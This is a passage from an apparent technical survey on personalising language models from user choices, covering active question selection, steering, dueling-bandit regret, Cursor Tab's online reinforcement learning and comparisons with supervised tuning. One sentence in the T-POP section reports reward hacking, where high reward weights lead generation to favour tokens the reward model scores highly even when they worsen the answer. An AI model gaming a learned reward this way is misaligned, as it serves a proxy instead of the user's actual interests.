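The full method, which combines AMPLe's update with selected questions, did best throughout, but early on neither part helped on its own. With the ordinary update, selecting questions instead of asking random ones nearly doubled the error after 20 answers. With random questions, AMPLe's update did worse than the ordinary one after 10 answers, and it also did worse early in the chat task (11.0 percent against 5.5).

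The results for the personalised responses were similar. After 10 answers, simulated users preferred AMPLe's responses 82 percent of the time over those from the ordinary update with random questions. When both methods used the ordinary update, selecting questions rather than asking random ones produced the preferred response only 47.6 percent of the time.

One possible reason is the copy problem. Under the ordinary likelihood, every hypothesis gives a nearly 50 percent chance of either choice when two items are almost identical, so even splitting tends to select these pairs although their answers reveal the least. AMPLe's update removes this tendency by treating any gap, however small, as decisive. If this explanation is right, the selection rule and the update have to match, and a developer could make an existing system worse by adding active selection.

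Some of AMPLe's advantage may also come from the choice of user. For the main comparisons, Oh and colleagues picked true weights with the available pairs densely concentrated around them, to make differences between methods easy to see. When they repeated the chat test across the whole range of possible weights, with about 10 percent noise and 30 answers, AMPLe had the lowest error in every part of the range. All methods did worse when the user made a new request each round, which is closer to how people use an assistant.

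### UserAlign with simulated users

Pădurean and colleagues first tested UserAlign on simulated users, played by GPT-4o-mini from short descriptions. On 100 questions from an existing benchmark, with 20 candidate answers each, UserAlign's final choice had a 96 percent win rate over GPT-4o's default answer, after an average of 21 comparisons. Choosing pairs at random gave a win rate of 82 percent after 20 comparisons.

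Deleting hypotheses accounts for much of the method's speed. A cautious version keeps every hypothesis that fits reasonably well. It comes with a proof that it will probably return a nearly optimal answer, a guarantee the faster version lacks. But it was still undecided when the researchers stopped it after 199 comparisons, and its win rate was 72 percent.

Random pairs also levelled off, at 84 percent after 199 comparisons. Twenty answers form only 190 pairs, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The random method picks its final answer by fitting weights to a general-purpose numerical description of each text, and that description may leave out part of what the simulated person cares about. UserAlign uses the same description but also compares the leading candidates directly, which can correct for a poor fit.

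A knockout, which is much simpler, would do the same. The winner of each comparison meets the next candidate until none are left. With 20 candidates, this takes 19 comparisons, requires no estimate of the user, and always finds the favourite of a consistent user. UserAlign needed 19 to 21 comparisons on average to finish with pools of this size, and 49 with pools of 40 images, for which a knockout would need 39. The experiments didn't include a knockout, but these counts suggest that UserAlign's advantage lies in stopping early. With a looser tolerance, it reached 85 percent on the benchmark after about five comparisons.

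### UserAlign with 960 participants

The same researchers then recruited 960 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some wanted food suggestions and others wanted images, such as concept art for a video game hero. Half played an assigned persona and half followed their own taste. UserAlign chose the pairs for half of the participants, and the rest saw random pairs. At the end, each participant compared the method's chosen output with the generating model's default, without knowing which was which.

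| Task | Comparisons | Random pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, assigned persona | 10 | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Food, own taste | 10 | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, assigned persona | 20 | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| Images, own taste | 20 | 79.2% | 82.4% |

The percentages are win rates over the default output. UserAlign had the higher win rate in every row, but the results were weaker for people following their own taste, which matter most for personalisation. For images, its advantage was 3.2 points after 20 comparisons and 1.5 points after 10. For food, it was 9.1 points after 10 comparisons and 5.9 after 5. All four differences favour UserAlign, but each win rate has a standard error of three to four points, so none is clearly distinguishable from chance.

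A persona may make the task easier by giving the participant one or two explicit criteria to apply every time. Someone choosing their own dinner may want several things at once and change their mind halfway, and the noise-free assumption should do harm in such cases.

Most of the benefit came from asking any questions, even random ones. For people following their own taste in food, an output picked at random from the pool beat the default 43.8 percent of the time. Ten random comparisons raised this to 76.7 percent, and UserAlign, which selects its comparisons, added another nine points. Those nine points can't be credited to selection alone, because the participants with random pairs also had the ordinary update without deletion. UserAlign also tends to show the current favourite repeatedly against new outputs, and people may come to like an output they have already chosen several times.

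Evidence from other kinds of feedback is also modest. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people corrected a robot with remarks such as "move farther from the stove". Selecting which movements to show, rather than showing them at random, improved participants' ratings by 8.3 percent on average.

### When selection doesn't beat random questions

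Selected questions did no better than random ones in AMPLe's ordinary-update results, and choosing clips by disagreement worsened performance on some tasks in the robot and Atari experiments mentioned at the start of the report. Zhao and Jun's experiments suggest that which selection rule works better can change as data accumulate. They trained reward models on recorded human choices between chat responses, pooled across people, and compared their rule with random selection and four established alternatives. A method designed to reduce overall uncertainty did well early but then improved slowly, while one that picks the pairs the model rates most nearly equal started slowly and caught up later. Their own rule, which combines the two signals, was the most accurate throughout.

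The clearest failure comes from a different task: finding which of two language models people prefer overall, using as few judgments as possible. A system for this task can choose which prompts to show. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded judgments from three datasets, two of them made up of human choices, and counted how often each rule for choosing prompts needed fewer judgments than uniform random sampling to reach a decision.

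Favouring the prompts with the most uncertain outcome was faster than random sampling in only 12, 38 and 17 percent of trials on the three datasets. Picking prompts on which the two models' responses shared the least wording was faster in 41 to 44 percent of trials. The best method, which asked a language model to predict which prompts would produce a clear preference, was faster in 57 to 59 percent.

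Uncertainty is a poor guide in this task because people may simply disagree about a prompt. Collecting more votes on that prompt confirms the disagreement without showing which model is better overall. Asking a user to compare an item with its exact copy can look like a good question for the same mistaken reason, though there the uncertainty comes from one user choosing at random.

The result doesn't carry over directly to learning one user's taste. Model ranking estimates an average over many prompts and judges, whereas a personal system estimates one user's position in a space that links all of that user's answers, so one well-chosen comparison can improve predictions about outputs the user has never seen. If the space describes the user badly, the answers are only weakly linked, and choosing questions carefully helps less.

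## How the feedback changes what the model does

The fast loop keeps the model's weights fixed. The system can instead use its estimate of the user's preferences to choose from a pool of finished answers or to steer each token as the model writes, or it can give the estimate as an extra input to a model trained to accept it.

### Picking, steering and conditioning

When the system picks from a pool, it has the model write several answers, computes each one's utility from the user's preference vector, and shows the answer with the highest utility. *Black-Box Test-Time Personalization* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) splits the loss in utility relative to the best possible answer into a generation gap and a selection gap. If the best possible answer is worth 10 to the user, the best one in the pool is worth 8, and the system shows one worth 5, the generation gap is 2 and the selection gap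 is 3. Knowing the user better can close only the selection gap.

A larger pool of candidate answers shrinks the generation gap but gives the system more near-ties to tell apart. In a test with 2,000 questions, a fixed table of scores represented each user's tastes, and answers scored between −1 and 1. The average loss per question fell from 1.21 with two candidates to 0.60 with ten, while picking at random lost 1.41 regardless of pool size.

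The pool of sampled answers often contains a good match that the system fails to select. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, sampled up to 64 answers per request and measured how closely each matched the wording of a text the user had really written. The best match kept improving as the pool grew to 64. General-purpose reward models achieved at most 23 percent of that improvement when selecting from the same pools. A small ranking network trained on this kind of match did better on all nine datasets, though it used the user's past writing rather than live choices.

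The same network could also influence the model's choice of tokens during generation, wherever no token was clearly the most likely. On short texts and long answers to questions, this did about as well as picking the best of two to four finished answers, while generating only one. Most of the available improvement still required choosing from a pool of finished answers.

Another way to steer is to add a vector to the model's internal activations. Developers find this steering vector by averaging the activations over texts that have a trait, such as formality, and subtracting the average over texts that don't. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested 36 traits on two small models, with GPT models as judges. Formal tone and step-by-step structure worked well, but rhyme and screenplay format hardly worked. Many traits were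 also weaker when the model had to write a summary or an email instead of answering the short questions used to find the vectors. Adding several vectors at once weakened all the traits or made the text incoherent, which is a serious drawback for a user whose preference vector has several large weights.

The third option is to train a model in advance to accept any preference vector without retraining. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes a method that puts the weights in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". In training, the researchers draw new weights for each request and reward the answer with the weighted sum of its scores. An answer that scores 0.5 on harmlessness and 0.9 on helpfulness gets 0.58 with the 80/20 weights and 0.82 with the weights swapped, so the model has to take the weights into account to get high rewards. Training took about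 nine GPU hours, a tenth of what separate models for different weights required.

The range of trade-offs the model can make depends on which preference weights it is trained on. Training mostly on balanced weights was enough for trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness, but a model trained this way lost most of its range between humour and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues therefore keep shifting the training towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst. Reward models supplied all the scores in these experiments, so the results show that the model can follow a preference vector, but not that a vector estimated from someone's choices would be accurate enough to be worth following.

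### T-POP from one choice to the next

T-POP combines steering with learning. Its reward model of the user is a small neural network that takes a numerical summary of a text as input. T-POP fits this network to the user's choices by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, with a penalty on large weights, as PReF does.

The language model considers its 40 most likely next tokens for each of the two answers. For the first answer, T-POP picks the token v with the highest value of

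$$\pi(v \mid \text{text so far}) + \omega\, r(\text{text so far} + v)$$

where π is the language model's probability, r is the predicted reward and ω sets how much the reward counts. For the second answer, it adds a bonus for uncertainty. The table shows an invented example in which the user has asked about compound interest, the model is choosing its first word, and ω is 1.

| First word | Probability | Predicted reward | Score, first answer | Bonus | Score, second answer |
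|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Interest | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Imagine | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Without T-POP, the model would most likely have started with "Compound". With T-POP, the first answer starts with "Interest" and the second with "Imagine". The bonus measures the network's uncertainty about the difference in reward between the two answers. Much like PReF's rule for choosing questions, it is smaller for differences that earlier pairs have already explored. Repeating the first answer's word earns no bonus, so T-POP is unlikely to show the user two identical answers.

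The second answer still has to score well on probability and predicted reward, so it should be reasonable as well as informative. The network learns from complete answers but has to score partial ones. This is awkward for a trait like brevity, because a partial answer can be short even when the full answer will be long.

Qu and colleagues tested T-POP on three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each simulated user always wanted the same kind of answer, either creative, verbose, concise or uplifting. GPT-4o made the user's choices by picking the answer that showed more of that quality. GPT-4o also judged the results, and preferred T-POP's answers to the unmodified model's 94.2 percent of the time. Two other language models judged a smaller set of results and preferred T-POP's answers 98.2 and 90.9 percent of the time, so the result doesn't depend on using GPT-4o both to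 make the choices and to judge the answers.

A separate reward model also scored the answers. T-POP's average score was 14.7 percent higher than that of AMULET, an earlier method that adjusts each token but doesn't learn from a user's choices. The advantage came from two of the three language models. On the third, Llama-3.1-8B, the methods practically tied, at 0.535 and 0.533.

Asking for the desired quality in the prompt achieves much of the win rate without any learning. Averaged over the same settings, it beat the unmodified model 88.6 percent of the time. For concise answers, the prompt and T-POP were within about one point of each other on every model. The comparison favours the prompt in one respect, because the prompt includes the preference, which T-POP has to learn. T-POP should be more useful for tastes that users can't put into words, but experiments with one-word qualities don't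 test this. They also don't cover users whose preferences change with the topic, a problem that *EXACT* (2026) identifies in methods of this kind.

T-POP learned quickly. In one test with a user who wanted concise answers, the unmodified model scored 0.39 and the prompt scored 0.44. T-POP reached 0.56 after five choices, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 at the end. The bonus helped a lot. After 20 choices, the full method scored 0.64, while a version that wrote its second answer at random scored 0.51.

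In a test with deliberately wrong feedback, some of the improvement probably came from something other than the user's feedback. Reversing 37 of 100 choices barely lowered the score, from 0.656 to 0.649. With 49 reversed, the choices were wrong almost as often as right and carried almost no information, but the score was still 0.610. With 89 reversed, the user was in effect asking for long answers, and the score was 0.493, compared with 0.451 for an untrained network.

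T-POP is also slow, taking about 23 seconds per request compared with 11 for AMULET. Its scores were best when ω, the weight on the predicted reward, was near 1. They fell at 2 and 5 because T-POP then favoured tokens with a high predicted reward even when they made the answer worse, a form of reward hacking.

### What a question costs the user

T-POP treats its task as a dueling bandit problem, in which the system learns only which of two outputs the user prefers in each round and tries to minimize the total utility lost over all rounds. The quality of every output it shows the user therefore counts, including those shown to collect feedback. UserAlign's final win rate, by contrast, does not measure the quality of the outputs the user read while giving feedback.

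Strong regret measures this loss. If the user's best available output has utility $u^*$ and the system shows outputs with utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$, the strong regret for that round is

$$(u^* - u_1) + (u^* - u_2)$$

Total regret is the sum of the regret from every round. Weak regret counts only the better of the two outputs, so it is zero whenever the user's favourite is one of them. In *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, Chen and Frazier (2017) use weak regret for a customer choosing a restaurant in a delivery app, who loses nothing as long as the favourite is listed. They use strong regret for a search engine that tests two ranking methods by mixing their results, because a bad method makes part of the page worse. An assistant that shows two full answers falls between these cases, since the user keeps the better one but may spend time reading both.

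How much value a system gives up to learn depends on the measure used. Suppose a tutor knows that a student values style A at 6 and style B at 5, and that the student never misclicks. The tutor has never tried style C, which has a 20 percent chance of being worth 10 to this student and is otherwise worth 0.

The tutor could show A and B every time, for a combined utility of 11. Or it could test C by showing it once next to A. C is worth 2 on average, so this pair has an average combined utility of 8, which is 3 less than A and B. If C turns out to be worth 10, the tutor can show C and A from then on, for a combined utility of 16, which is 5 more than A and B. This happens one time in five, so the test adds an average of 1 to the utility of every later question.

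| Questions in the session | Expected strong regret, always A and B | Expected strong regret, testing C first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 26 | 20 |
| 24 | 62.4 | 42.4 |

The test is worthwhile only if more than three questions remain after it. If the student sometimes misclicked, the tutor would have to test C several times to be sure, and more questions would have to follow to make up for those tests. Under weak regret, the test would add no regret, because A stays on the screen either way.

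After the test, the tutor still loses an average of 1.6 per question, although it knows everything about the student's tastes. Puech and colleagues point out that a system that has to show two different outputs always has a loss equal to the gap between the best output and the second best. In their benchmark, they subtract this unavoidable loss before scoring methods such as their own, CODuel.

Chen and Frazier's algorithm keeps the current winner on the screen and brings in challengers. Its expected total weak regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. No algorithm can achieve this for strong regret, whose total must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, because occasional challengers keep adding to it.

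Some of T-POP's researchers have since helped develop a rule that weighs the cost of a question against its benefit directly. Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Persona*, show the current favourite next to the challenger with the smallest value of

$$\frac{(\text{estimated utility gap})^2}{\text{expected information}}$$

Suppose one challenger is 0.2 worse than the favourite and would provide 0.05 bits, and another is 0.4 worse and would provide 0.4 bits. Their ratios of squared shortfall to information are 0.8 and 0.4. The rule picks the second, which has the lower ratio because it would provide eight times as much information with only twice the shortfall.

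The tests of the rule used pools of 400 writing personas and ten comparisons per request. In the version where a language model played the user, the baseline was an answer the same model wrote from the request and the user's history, without a chosen persona. Averaged over seven datasets, the rule's final answers beat this baseline 83.6 percent of the time, while the best alternative beat it 79.3 percent of the time. Ten comparisons per request is a lot to ask of a real person, though.

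Neither this ratio nor T-POP's bonus depends on how many questions remain. Both may explore less as evidence accumulates, but neither would stop testing styles just because the student is about to leave. T-POP's operator can stop the testing manually by freezing the reward model and showing only the first answer.

### Cursor Tab and the slow loop

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company behind the code editor Cursor retrains its autocomplete model, Cursor Tab, using developers' accept/reject decisions. The model runs whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to over 400 million requests a day. Each time, it can show a suggestion or show nothing.

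An assistant can avoid bad suggestions with a separate filter. GitHub Copilot had one in 2022, which used 11 features of the situation to compute a score and hid any suggestion that scored below 15 percent. Cursor instead wanted the model to stop producing suggestions that developers would reject, so it gave the model a reward for each outcome. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues describe, the reward is 0.75 for an acceptance, −0.25 for a rejection and 0 for showing nothing. If the developer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

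$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The average reward for a suggestion is positive only when p, its chance of acceptance, is above 25 percent. A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10 percent chance has an average reward of −0.15, so the model does better by not making it. The developers can set any other threshold c by rewarding acceptances with 1 − c and rejections with −c.

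The simplified reward is the same for an accepted bracket as for an accepted function, so it would encourage the bias toward very short suggestions that Mozannar and colleagues found when they ranked code by its chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

### How rewards change the weights

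Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which adjusts the model's weights in the direction that raises its average reward. The direction comes from the formula

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the average reward, s for the situation (the code and the cursor position), a for the action (a particular suggestion or silence), and R for the reward. The gradient of log π is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of that action. Multiplying it by the reward makes rewarded actions more likely and punished ones less likely.

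Suppose the model shows a suggestion half the time in a situation where developers accept one in ten. In 100 requests, it shows 50 suggestions, and developers accept 5 and reject 45. At 0.75 per acceptance and −0.25 per rejection, the total reward is 3.75 − 11.25, or −7.5, so the update makes the model show suggestions less often in that situation. If developers accepted 20 of the 50, the total would be +7.5, and the update would make the model show them more often. The model has to act with some randomness for this to work, because it can't learn the value of an action it never tries.

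The average in the formula is over actions that the current model would take, so the method needs on-policy data. Suppose nine tenths of the old model's suggestions were closing brackets and one tenth were whole functions, and the updated model makes equal numbers of each. The old log then has too few functions. Cursor could correct for this by counting each function nine times as heavily as each bracket, but then a handful of functions accepted or rejected by chance would dominate the update. Reweighting also can't help with kinds of suggestions that the old model never made.

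Cursor solves this by releasing each new version to users and collecting fresh feedback. Releasing a version and gathering the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, the model handles 25 to 33 million in that time.

The resulting model makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accept them at a 28 percent higher rate. For the same number of requests, developers would accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the reduction would be almost entirely in rejected suggestions. If the old acceptance rate had been 20 percent, for example, rejections per 100 old suggestions would have fallen from 80 to 59 while acceptances stayed at about 20. The company doesn't give the actual rates or explain how it compared the models, so other changes between the two versions may account for part of the improvement.

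This loop adapts a single model to all users. Suppose one kind of developer would accept a suggestion 40 percent of the time and another would accept it 10 percent of the time. If the two kinds are equally common, the average acceptance rate is 25 percent, and training favors neither showing the suggestion nor staying silent. A system that learned each developer's preferences would show it to the first kind and hide it from the second. Cursor's model can do this only if something in the code it sees indicates which kind of developer is typing.

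### Which loops are reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy from the rewards its own actions bring. Cursor Tab learns this way. Christiano and colleagues also trained agents this way to play Atari games, but used predicted rewards in place of real ones. Lee and colleagues' model used reinforcement learning too, but it finished learning before any user arrived.

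T-POP learns by repeatedly fitting a statistical model to the recorded choices, and a fixed formula turns the model's predictions into tokens. PReF, AMPLe, UserAlign and the tutoring system work the same way. Textbooks often treat bandit problems as the simplest case of reinforcement learning, because the system's choices affect what it learns. Strictly, though, reinforcement learning also covers actions that change the situations the system faces next, whereas these methods assume that showing a student one pair of answers doesn't change what the student asks afterwards.

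Autocomplete has this sequential element because it can be better to delay a suggestion. *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete* (Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard, 2024) considers a user who has typed "th" and is equally likely to want "this" or "they". Suppose a correct suggestion earns 0.6 for each letter it completes and a wrong one loses 0.4 per letter. Suggesting a word now earns 0.2 on average, so a system that looks only one step ahead will do it. If the guess is wrong, the system can suggest the right word after the next letter, which raises the average to 0.5. But waiting for that letter before suggesting a word always earns 0.6.

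Such cases were rare. With the 500 most likely words, the best far-sighted policy and the best one-step policy differed in at most about 2 percent of situations. When the researchers trained policies on simulated users who never made typos and always accepted correct suggestions, the best reinforcement learning method scored 9.37 per sentence, and a fixed rule that showed any suggestion with a probability above 30 percent scored 9.27. The difference was within the margin of error.

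Chitnis and colleagues also measured how much suggestions slowed nine real people, who typed sentences with and without them. A correct suggestion delayed the next keystroke by about 9 milliseconds and a wrong one by about 50. Because these delays were so small, the fastest policy for the simulated user was to show the top suggestion every time, however unlikely it was. Earlier research had found that people don't want constant suggestions, and Chitnis and colleagues conclude that typing speed alone is the wrong thing to reward.

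## How much user data is needed compared with supervised tuning

PReF estimates a new user's preferences from 10 to 20 choices, whereas supervised tuning for one person can use thousands of examples. These counts aren't enough to compare the methods' total requirements, because a choice and a written example take different amounts of work and PReF also relies on data from other users. A fair comparison has to include the number of answers each user gives, the time those answers take, the amount of data developers gather from other people beforehand, and the computation needed to adapt the model to each user.

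The number of examples a method uses doesn't determine how much computation or user time it needs. In *20 Questions*, a Stanford student project, Ryan adapted a language model to each simulated user with only 20 choices, but the training then took about ten hours on two graphics processors. In *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025) tuned models on up to 46,600 examples from a single developer. This took none of the developer's time, because the examples came from code the developer had already published.

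### The argument for choices

A system that learns from choices should need less from each user than supervised tuning does if choosing is easier than writing and a few choices are enough to find out what a user wants.

Some users, like the digital artist, can only choose between outputs. For users who could also write a response themselves, choosing may not be much faster. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written response and $0.67 for a comparison, and estimates from these that a written response costs one to two times as much. The prices are for annotators' work, so they only roughly indicate how long a user would take.

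The gap in time between choosing an answer and writing one could be wider for long answers. Suppose a user reads 240 words a minute and composes 20. Choosing between two 200-word answers takes 100 seconds, and writing one takes ten minutes, six times as long. But if the user has already sent a suitable email, providing it as an example takes almost no time.

Each choice gives at most one bit of information about the user. Ten choices can come out in only $2^{10}$ = 1,024 ways, so a system that knows nothing else about its users can sort them into at most 1,024 groups. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes N choices as an N-bit representation of the user.

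Ten choices can be enough to learn a user's preferences only if the system starts with information about how users differ, because even twenty independent yes-or-no preferences would make more than a million kinds of user. PReF gets this information from other users' choices. Identifying one of its 84 simulated users takes 6.4 bits, so seven error-free choices could be enough.

Ryan's experiments show how much this preparation matters. Each simulated user followed a simple rule, such as always preferring the shorter answer. In one version, Ryan applied DPO directly to 20 of the user's choices. In the other, Ryan first trained a reward model on eight different rules, such as preferring more readable text, using about 58,000 pairs of answers. The user's 20 choices were then needed only to set the weights in the model's last layer. Ryan used the resulting personal reward model to pick the better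 answer in each of 1,000 existing pairs, then tuned the language model on those pairs.

| The simulated user prefers | DPO on 20 choices | Written instruction | 20 choices with a prepared reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter answers | 52.3% | 58.8% | 97.7% |
| Lowercase letters | 48.0% | 66.5% | 71.4% |
| Adjectives and adverbs | 51.5% | 61.1% | 82.7% |

The percentages are win rates over the untuned model, with the user's rule as the judge. DPO on 20 choices produced almost no improvement. The same number of choices worked far better with the prepared reward model, although none of the eight training rules matched the user's. Part of the difference may come from the pairs shown to the user, since the full method selected its pairs and DPO used random ones.

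The personal reward model correctly predicted only 55 percent of the adjective-loving user's choices, yet tuning on its labels produced a model that won 82.7 percent of comparisons. A slight bias towards adjectives, repeated over 1,000 pairs, was apparently enough. For the user who preferred short answers, the tuned model followed the rule but often wrote only a few words and became less helpful, because the personal reward model no longer rewarded helpfulness.

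### What PReF saves

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a reward model trained on one user's choices alone. That model needed more than 500 choices to reach its full performance, about 25 times as many as PReF needed for the same result. The gap shows how much other users' data can reduce the number of choices needed from a new user. The comparison can't establish an advantage over supervised tuning, because the baseline also learned from choices rather than from written examples.

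The choices saved per user also have to make up for those gathered beforehand. If PReF needs 20 choices from each user and a separate model needs 500, PReF saves 480 per user. At that rate, it takes 18 new users to make up for the 8,400 choices behind its first set of base rewards, and 230 to make up for the roughly 110,000 behind its PRISM version. GPT-4o made all these choices, so they took no human time. Other methods also train on more data beforehand so that they need less from each user. *POPI* (2025), for example, uses four to eight choices per user after training on 20,000 examples per dataset.

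Writing an instruction is a more practical alternative for most users. PRISM's participants had each written one describing how they wanted a language model to behave. Answers that followed these instructions had a win rate of 61.9 percent over unpersonalised answers. PReF's answers reached 76.7 percent after five choices and 80.2 percent after ten.

A language model judged these answers instead of the participants. The test also favoured PReF because it had learned from choices that GPT-4o made while role-playing PRISM participants. The participants had no similar chance to learn what a simulated judge would prefer before they wrote their instructions.

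The human study avoids this problem. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, and showed each of them 30 pairs of answers. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate each volunteer's preferences. In the other 15 pairs, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a personalised revision of it. The volunteers didn't know when the test began. The personalised answers had a win rate of 67 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 57.4 to 76.6).

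For each personalised answer, GPT-4o wrote many revisions of its default answer using randomly chosen traits, and PReF picked the one that best matched the volunteer's estimated preferences. The study didn't test randomly picked revisions, so some of the advantage could come from revision alone. It also had no supervised baseline, because the researchers couldn't tune GPT-4o.

### FSPO against supervised tuning

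Singh and colleagues compared choices with a form of supervised tuning. Their method, Few-Shot Preference Optimization (FSPO), puts a user's earlier choices in the prompt along with the new question. FSPO first trains the model on many simulated users. For each one, the model reads some of the user's choices and learns to favour the answer that user picked in another pair. This teaches the model to use a list of choices, so it needs no further training for a new user.

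The supervised baseline got the same choices in its prompt but trained with a different loss. If C is the list of earlier choices, x the new question, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ the answers the user picked and rejected, the two losses are

$$\text{supervised: } -\log \pi(y_w \mid x, C)$$

$$\text{FSPO: } \left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x, C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, C)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x, C)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x, C)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

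As in KTO, π is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model. The supervised loss makes everything about the chosen answer more likely, including the grammar and facts it shares with the rejected one. FSPO's loss depends on how the two answers differ, and those differences reveal the user's taste. The loss is lowest at a fixed margin between the answers, set by β, so pushing them further apart does not lower it.

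| Task | Supervised tuning | FSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, user types seen in training | 65.6% | 80.4% |
| Reviews, users between those types | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| Explanations for five education levels | 91.2% | 97.8% |
| Explanations for users with mixed expertise | 82.9% | 91.8% |
| General questions, 1,500 personas | 62.8% | 82.6% |

These are win rates over the untuned model, with simulated users and a language model as the judge. The review results use eight choices per user. FSPO had the highest win rate on every task, but it led by only about three points for users whose preferences fell between the types used in training.

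Both methods got the same number of choices, so the table shows that FSPO makes better use of them but doesn't show whether it needs fewer. Some of FSPO's lead may not come from personalisation. On the general questions, a baseline that used the same kind of loss, apparently without the user's choices in the prompt, scored 72.4 percent, about halfway between supervised tuning and FSPO.

FSPO needs little data from each user because it draws on over a million simulated choices gathered beforehand. The simulated users were also unusually decisive, because Singh and colleagues kept adding detail to each persona until it implied a clear preference. On average, this reduced the noise in an answer from 0.92 bits to 0.19, so the most that a choice could reveal rose from 0.08 bits to 0.81. At 0.08 bits per choice, ten choices would reveal less than one bit about the user. A real person with no firm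 opinion about a question may be closer to the unrefined personas.

Singh and colleagues also tested FSPO on 50 real people, who each answered 11 questions. The participants preferred FSPO's answers to the untuned model's 68.2 percent of the time, and to a supervised model's 72.3 percent of the time. But the supervised model had learned from a variety of answers and wasn't tuned to the individual, so this test doesn't compare two ways of personalising.

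Two other comparisons of DPO with supervised tuning had conflicting results. In *GRAVITY* (2025), DPO on pairs built from users' profiles improved personalisation more than supervised tuning, as judged by GPT-4o. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO did worse than two methods based on supervised tuning on most tasks, which the paper attributes to weak preference pairs. A pair whose outputs differ in ways that have little to do with the user's taste can mislead DPO.

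Developers can also use supervised tuning without asking the user to write anything. *FaST* (2025) first learns a reward model from a user's choices, then uses the language model to generate several answers to each request and ranks them with the reward model. The developer can run supervised tuning on the best answers or DPO on the ranked pairs, so both methods can use the same data from the user.

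### What a fixed budget buys

Raghavendra and colleagues tested written examples against comparisons under a fixed annotation budget. In more than 1,000 training runs, they tuned models on 100 to 20,000 examples for summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. In the main experiments, a written example and a comparison each counted as one unit of the budget.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only written ones worked best. With more, it was better for most of them to be comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter written worked as well as 20,000 with three quarters written.

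Comparisons alone worked poorly, especially in mathematics. The untuned models often gave answers without showing any steps, and DPO discourages a model from moving far from its starting behaviour. After 10,000 comparisons, the model showed some reasoning but still didn't follow the required format. Replacing a tenth of the comparisons with written solutions fixed this.

These models were meant for general use and started without any instruction training. A personal system normally starts from a finished assistant, so its user doesn't have to teach it how to lay out a solution. The result for small budgets still matters because few people will ever provide 1,000 examples. That result suggests that a developer who wants to change a model's weights using only one person's data should prefer written examples.

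Training directly on a small number of comparisons can make a model worse. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) ran supervised tuning on the winning answers from human comparisons, followed by DPO on the pairs. One model's win rate against reference summaries fell from 41 percent to 20 percent after training on 230 comparisons, and it took about 6,000 to recover. Two other models began near zero on this task and barely improved with up to 769 comparisons. A language model judged the summaries. The comparisons came from many people, but a single user's data would be at least as scarce.

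The same experiments help explain why personalisation methods so often use simulated users for their earlier data. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a comparison costs at least $1.30 when made by a person and one or two cents when made entirely by language models. At those prices, the 110,000 choices behind PReF's PRISM version would cost about $143,000 from people and between $1,100 and $2,100 from models. A system can learn some of the ways users might differ from simulated choices, though not what a particular user likes.

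### Tuning on one developer's code

Programmers are an exception to the shortage of personal data because they produce examples of what they want as they work. Giagnorio and colleagues collected code from 136 developers at two open-source organisations, Apache and Spring, with 1,000 to 46,600 training examples per developer. In each example, they hid the end of some code the developer had added and trained a model to fill it in. They tested the model on the developer's 500 most recent examples and counted how often it reproduced the missing code exactly.

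Tuning a small model on each developer's own code significantly improved the results for 41 developers and worsened them for three. Tuning it on the whole organisation's code helped 87 developers. The results for the developer with the most examples show that the organisation's data had the advantage of size.

| Additional training data | Examples | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51.2% |
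| The developer's own code | 46,600 | 60.8% |
| Random sample of the organisation's code | 46,600 | 57.2% |
| The organisation's code | 888,000 | 61.8% |
| Code from other projects | 888,000 | 48.8% |

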